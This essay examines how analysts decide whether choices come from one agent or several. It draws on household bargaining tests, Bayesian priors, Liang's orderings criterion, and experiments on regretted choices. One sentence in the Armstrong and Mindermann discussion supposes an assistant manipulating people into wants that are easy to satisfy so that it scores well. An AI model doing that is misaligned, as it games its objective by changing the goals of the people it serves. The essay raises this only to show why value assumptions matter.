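*Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) analyses what such facts can test and identify. *Does personality affect the allocation of resources within households?* (2023), which treats the partners' personalities as distribution factors, explains that when prices do not vary, the constant ratio is the only restriction the collective model places on purchases. It also describes an equivalent test, in which the analyst holds purchases of one good fixed. Since purchases of that good already reflect the balance of power, the remaining factors should have no further effect on other purchases.

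Facts that affect only bargaining power are hard to find. A conscientious wife may get her way more often, but she may also want different things. A benefit payment is a better candidate, particularly if the law changes who receives it, because the couple did not choose the change.

### Whether singles are a fair comparison

People who live alone differ from people in couples in more than household size. In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) tests whether the two groups have the same mixture of preferences. Hubner combines each couple with a single man and a single woman, then checks whether the couple could have made its purchases if the partners had the preferences the two singles revealed.

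With three goods and three periods, there are 64 possible patterns of revealed preference for a single person and 512 for a couple. Matching a couple with a single man and a single woman gives about 2.1 million combinations of patterns, but the partners could share the singles' preferences in only 2,996 of them. If preferences are distributed the same way among singles and partners, some weighting of these 2,996 combinations must reproduce how often each pattern occurs in the data.

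Hubner clearly rejects this for Dutch households, but the results for Russian and Spanish households are more mixed. At the 5% level, the test rejects in two of ten sets of years for Russian households and in four of ten sets of quarters for Spanish ones, and no Spanish sample had more than 15 singles. In the Dutch data, the test still rejects in four of six groups when only people of similar age and education are compared. Living together may change people's tastes, or people with certain tastes may be more likely to find a partner.

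A difference in tastes does not invalidate the comparison in the Russian study of 2009, which only requires singles to be as consistent as each partner would be. People can be equally consistent about different things. In Hubner's Dutch data, however, 83 of 463 singles failed the one-buyer test, although the record covered only three years and three broad kinds of goods. An analyst who did not know that these people lived alone would have concluded that 18% of them were more than one agent. Clothing was one of the three goods, and someone with steady tastes may buy a winter coat one year and none the next. Of the 605 Dutch couples, 598 passed the two-buyer test.

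The one-buyer test gave no false alarms among 108 Russian singles but many among Dutch singles. The reliability of a failed test depends on the goods, the period and the quality of the records. Researchers can discover this only because they know who lives alone.

A failure of the two-buyer test would also be ambiguous, since two people may bargain badly. In rural Burkina Faso, families used less labour and other inputs on plots that women farmed than on comparable plots that men farmed, so they could have grown more by moving some of these inputs to the women's plots. Changes in what a household can produce may also look like changes in bargaining power. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) therefore lets both parents' productivity at home and their bargaining weights vary between observations.

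### When the parties share one body

Many of these methods also apply to a single person's shopping. An analyst can search the canteen diner's purchases for loops, or estimate how he responds to prices and calculate the rank of the asymmetry. But the analyst has no independent count of his subagents with which to check how often the tests are wrong, and can't observe the subagent that loves spicy food living alone.

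There are also no goods that only one subagent uses. When the diner eats a mild meal, the subagent that loves spicy food has eaten it too. The analyst could assume that spicy meals benefit only one subagent and mild meals only the other, but this would assume that the two subagents exist before testing for them.

Money is no easier to assign, because a payment to the diner can't be directed to one subagent. A distribution factor must shift power without changing tastes. Hunger, tiredness or alcohol might shift control from one subagent to another, much as a benefit payment shifts power within a couple, but these conditions could also easily change what a single agent wants. If the diner orders spicier food after two beers, the analyst cannot tell whether the beer put a different subagent in charge or changed a single agent's tastes.

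## What the modeller decides before fitting

An analyst who cannot count the diner's subagents directly has to start with some belief about whether he has any. Bayes' rule shows how far the record of his meals can change that belief. Let *N* stand for a single noisy agent, *C* for a coalition and *D* for the record. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid N)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(N)}$$

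The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before the analyst sees any meals. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record is under each model. If the two models are observationally equivalent, this ratio is one, so an analyst who starts with odds of one to four on a coalition will still have those odds after ten thousand meals.

If the models are not equivalent, the record can outweigh the prior odds. In the canteen record with two choices a day, the diner's choices differed on only 20 days in a hundred, whereas those of a single agent with independent errors would differ on about 48. A model with two subagents, who each stay in charge for a whole day and err 11% of the time, fits the record about 50 million times better. Prior odds of one to four for the two subagents therefore become more than ten million to one in their favour.

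These odds compare only the two models on the analyst's list. Suppose a single agent always prefers spicy food, but on 37% of days a blocked nose makes the mild meal seem better all day. If he also mistakenly picks the meal that seems worse 11% of the time, a model of him predicts exactly the same record as the two-subagent model. An analyst who left this model off the list gave it a prior probability of zero, which no number of meals can raise. For the same reason, a long 60/40 tally supports a coalition only for an analyst who has already ruled out frequent errors.

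### Five decisions about the unit of agency

An analyst makes at least five decisions that affect how many agents a model can find. The table gives an example of each from the studies described so far.

| Decision | Example | What the example excludes |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents to allow | Borah and Garg assume two selves | Any other number |
| What shape noise may take | Logit errors are independent across meals | One agent with opposed errors about spicy and mild food |
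| How control passes | Birnbaum and Bahra let preferences change only between blocks | Subagents who replace each other within a block |
| How long a goal must last | Sheng and colleagues stopped at four reward functions because the segments became too short to interpret | Goals that last only a moment |
| What an extra agent costs | Houtman and Maks always use one ordering | A second ordering, however many choices it explains |

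Excluding a possibility assigns it a prior probability of zero. An analyst can also give a possibility a low prior probability without excluding it, for example by treating short periods of control as less likely than long ones.

The minimum duration of a goal has a particularly large effect. If a goal can last for a single choice, the analyst can attribute every slip of the hand to a subagent that briefly took control. If a goal has to last for the whole record, the change in Participant 134's priorities becomes a long series of errors. The analyst can't determine from a list of choices alone where to set the minimum between these extremes.

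### The price of another ordering

Liang's method states the cost of an extra agent openly, through the weight λ that it puts on each of the *ε<sub>k</sub>* unexplained choices. A small calculation shows what prior this implies. Suppose every menu has two options, and each unexplained choice is an error with probability *p*. Suppose also that each extra ordering divides the prior probability by a number *B*. If the analyst may credit each choice to any ordering that explains it, the posterior probability of *k* orderings is proportional to

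$$B^{-k}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\varepsilon_k}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into Liang's criterion, with

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln\big((1-p)/p\big)}{\ln B}$$

At an error rate of 5%, each newly explained choice multiplies the odds for the extra ordering by 19. If the analyst requires an ordering to explain 25 of 500 choices, as in the analysis of Danish milk, *B* is 19<sup>25</sup>, or about 10<sup>32</sup>.

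No sensible analyst would start out that certain that no further ordering exists. The number is so large because the calculation lets the analyst attribute each choice to any ordering. An extra ordering can then fit errors as well as real preferences, and a longer record contains more errors. Liang's theorem therefore sets the requirement as a share of the record. With 1,000 choices, an ordering would have to explain 50, and *B* would rise to about 10<sup>64</sup>. A belief held before seeing the choices would not depend on their number, so λ is partly a prior and partly a protection against fitting noise.

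A full probability model specifies how often each subagent is in charge, so adding a subagent does not automatically improve the fit. In the canteen tally, a second subagent in charge 40% of the time makes each mild meal exactly as likely as a 40% error rate does. It therefore doesn't improve the fit, and even a tiny prior penalty is enough to reject it. Liang's method differs only in how it accounts for control, but it finds two orderings in the same tally whenever the required share is below 40%.

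The choices tie the number of orderings to the error rate. Liang proves that, in a long record, the range of λ that returns the true number of orderings also limits how common errors can be. An analyst who knew the error rate from other evidence could therefore rule out some counts.

### Serving the wrong goal

The choice of prior matters in practice when someone acts on the diner's behalf. Suppose an assistant brings him lunch, with a loss of 1 for each meal he does not want. The assistant can bring the spicy meal every day, or bring whichever meal the diner picks that day.

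| Average cost per meal | Mild choices are slips | Mild choices belong to a second self |
|---|---|---|
| Always spicy | 0 | 0.4 |
| Copy his choices | 0.4 | 0 |

If *q* is the probability that the mild choices are slips, the expected loss is 0.4(1 − *q*) from always bringing the spicy meal and 0.4*q* from copying him. The assistant should always bring the spicy meal if *q* is above one half and copy him if it is below. The tally does not change *q*, so the decision depends entirely on the prior odds.

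The two errors need not be equally bad. If ignoring a second self is three times as bad as letting a slip stand, the assistant should bring only spicy meals when *q* is above three quarters. If the errors are equally bad and the odds are even, either policy has an expected loss of 0.2 per meal, or 50 over 250 lunches. Settling the question, for example by asking the diner twice a day, is therefore worth at most 50.

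Planners face a similar problem with defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. People may stay with a default because switching is a real burden or because they never get round to it. In *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck find that in a broad class of models a planner cannot determine the best policy without deciding between these explanations. The first explanation favours a default that few people will want to leave, while the second favours making people choose for themselves.

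In an earlier draft, Goldin and Reck applied this to 401(k) plans, American workplace pensions. Their figures imply that employees behaved as if opting out of the default cost them about $2,000. The best policy was to promote active choice if less than 6% to 9% of that cost was a real burden, and otherwise to minimise opt-outs. A planner therefore doesn't need to know the exact share. Two planners who put it at 30% and 90% disagree about employees' motives, but both should minimise opt-outs.

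### Is the number of agents a fact?

An analyst may not think there is a true number of orderings to find. Liang allows for this in an alternative reading of her model, in which the chooser may have many different preferences and the analyst wants a short description that accounts for most of the choices. Two orderings can then be a better summary than six, even if the chooser does not actually have two. Liang also accepts that preference and error cannot always be separated, even in concept, and she applies her method to choosers who follow a few stable preferences most of the time.

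The best short description of past choices can fail when circumstances change. Imagine three housemates who take turns to choose a shared meal.

| Housemate | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ann | Spicy, medium, mild |
| Ben | Spicy, mild, medium |
| Cat | Mild, medium, spicy |

Whatever Ben picks from a menu, either Ann or Cat would pick too. Two rankings therefore explain every meal, and Liang uses three rankings with this structure as an example of a needlessly complex account. But if Cat moves out, an analyst who counted two people will expect the house to choose medium over mild every time, while Ben will still choose mild on his turn. The third housemate therefore matters for prediction, even though the earlier meals gave no sign of him.

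It is less clear what the equivalent of Cat's departure would be for a single diner. If a drug or an injury could remove one pattern of choice and leave the others intact, the number of patterns would be a fact about him in much the same way. But if every intervention changed all his choices a little, there might be no fact about how many patterns he has.

The essay *agency is not a natural kind* defends a more general version of the descriptive view. It treats agency as a useful summary of many impulses, habits and emotions, with no clear boundary in nature between agents and everything else. It compares this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, in which calling someone "the same person" over time is a convenient way to summarise other facts. On this view, once we know what the diner would choose in every circumstance and what causes each choice, there would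 be nothing further to discover about how many agents he is.

One reply to the essay is that useful scientific concepts often lack sharp boundaries, and that agency may be as legitimate as many concepts in biology. Someone who regards the count as a summary can still accept that some counts are wrong, as the count of two housemates was. So the two sides disagree mainly about cases where every fact about causes and choices is known and two counts still fit.

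A more ambitious view is that subagents are real parts that a theory of agency should describe. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests, understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. They bargain with one another and with a higher-level goal of making the whole more systematic. Ngo sees the same pattern in a person who respects the wishes of his younger selves and in the United States as a coalition of states.

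Ngo presents this as an assumption and considers it less plausible for low-level subagents than for ones that correspond to a broad view of the world. The assumption does suggest a pattern to look for in choices. If the diner's taste for spice protects itself, he might prepay for spicy meals later in the week on days when that taste controls his choices, and pay a fee to cancel them on other days. Subagents that only took turns at random would not produce such conflicts. But a single agent who does not foresee changes in his appetite could also order and cancel. One critic objects that Ngo's essay gives no details of how it models goals, and without them it is hard to say which observations would count against it.

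The formal theory gives no natural level at which to stop dividing an agent into subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that an analyst can replace any member of a logarithmic pool with several smaller members whose own pool equals the original member, without changing the behaviour of the whole. They also prove that a member can gain from joining a coalition while one of its own parts loses. For example, a household might benefit by this measure from joining a cooperative while one person in it is worse off, so whether everyone benefits depends on whether the analyst counts households or people.

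Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests that the count rests on a normative assumption, which observation cannot supply. They express the problem in terms of probability. To learn a reward function *R* from a policy π, the analyst needs the likelihood

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

where the sum runs over all planners *p*. Without a prior over planners, this likelihood is undefined, so the analyst cannot even begin to update. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. With several subagents, the sum runs over aggregation rules instead, and the analyst needs a prior over those as well.

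One of their examples shows why this prior is partly a judgement about values. Someone changes a person's behaviour with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. We could say that the person now has different goals and pursues them well, or that the person has the same goals but the interference makes them act against those goals. Both accounts fit everything the person does. If the canteen's diner began to take mild meals after a manipulative advertising campaign, the analyst would have to decide whether the campaign gave him a second goal or a lasting error. An assistant that allows that interference can change people's goals may have a reason to interfere, because it could score well by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy.

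This argument is stronger about which goals deserve weight than about how many parts there are. Counting three housemates requires no normative assumption, and someone might likewise discover that one process in the diner's brain leads to spicy meals and another to mild ones. That discovery would not settle whether the second process is a self whose wishes matter or a craving he would be better off without, and the assistant needs an answer before it serves him lunch.

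### Evidence from outside the choices

Knowing how the diner makes his choices could make one model more likely than another that predicts the same meals. Suppose a brain scan at breakfast reveals a signal that predicts which meal he will take at noon. This would rule out one kind of noise, slips of the hand at the counter, but a change of goals or a misjudgement that begins at breakfast could still explain the signal. To tell these two apart, the analyst has to know whether the signal represents what the diner wants or how he expects the food to taste.

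Armstrong and Mindermann call this the symbol grounding problem. Nothing in a brain comes with a name, unlike the variables in Alice's poker program. We might watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already rely on many normative assumptions when they interpret one another this way.

The analyst could instead show the diner his own record and ask which meals he regrets. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) define a mistake in roughly this way, as a choice that breaks a rule and that the person would not stand by after understanding the violation. Their laboratory experiment had 110 participants and covered six rules of rational choice. Participants first decided whether they wanted each rule to make relevant choices for them, and about 85% did. They then chose between gambles themselves. When their choices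 broke a rule they had wanted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule, or leave both unchanged.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Choice consistency | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

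In the remaining cases, participants did both or made changes that still broke the rule. The first row is most relevant to the canteen, because those participants had given different answers to the same question. Most of them treated the difference as an error.

People might also revise their choices simply because a researcher has pointed out a conflict. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included an opposite for each rule, such as one that always reverses the earlier choice. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. Choice consistency and transitivity were the only rules for which people changed their choices to fit the rule clearly more often than to fit its opposite. In a new experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for choice consistency, though the effects were smaller.

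They found no such difference for the rule about making the same choice every time. But so few participants had selected its opposite that there were only seven conflicts to compare with, which could easily be too few to show a real difference. The 79% is still weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how many people would have revised their choices under any rule they had agreed to. It also may not apply to lunch, since someone can want to choose consistently between gambles within an hour and still not want to eat the same meal every day.

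Conflicts that people leave in place are not good evidence of a second goal. In one version of the experiment, participants paid $1 for each rule they declined, so they selected more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that fatigue contributed to this, and a tired participant may leave a mistake uncorrected.

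Using these answers as evidence about goals requires a further assumption. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that revised choices better reflect what people want, because people make them with more information. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) measure attitudes to risk the same way in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, by showing people their inconsistent choices and letting them reconsider. This is reasonable if people have the same goals when they reconsider as when they first chose. But in a coalition, the subagent in charge during the interview may disown another subagent's choices.

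The analyst can partly allow for this by repeating the interview. Suppose each of the diner's two subagents would call the other's meals mistakes, and a random draw each morning puts the one who loves spicy food in charge 60% of the time. If the diner were a single agent who loves spicy food but sometimes slips, he would regret the mild meals in every interview. If he were the coalition, he would regret them in 60% of interviews. One interview in which he regrets the mild meals therefore raises the odds that he is a single agent by a factor of only 1.7, but ten such interviews on separate days raise them by a factor of about 165. If he regrets the mild meals on some days and the spicy ones on others, he cannot be a single agent with a fixed taste and a reliable view of his own mistakes.

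Even ten matching answers would not rule out every coalition. The subagent that prefers mild food might choose lunch on 40% of days but never answer interview questions, so the diner's answers would always express the preference for spicy food. An analyst who accepts the diner's stated regrets as final assumes that whoever answers the questions speaks for the whole person.
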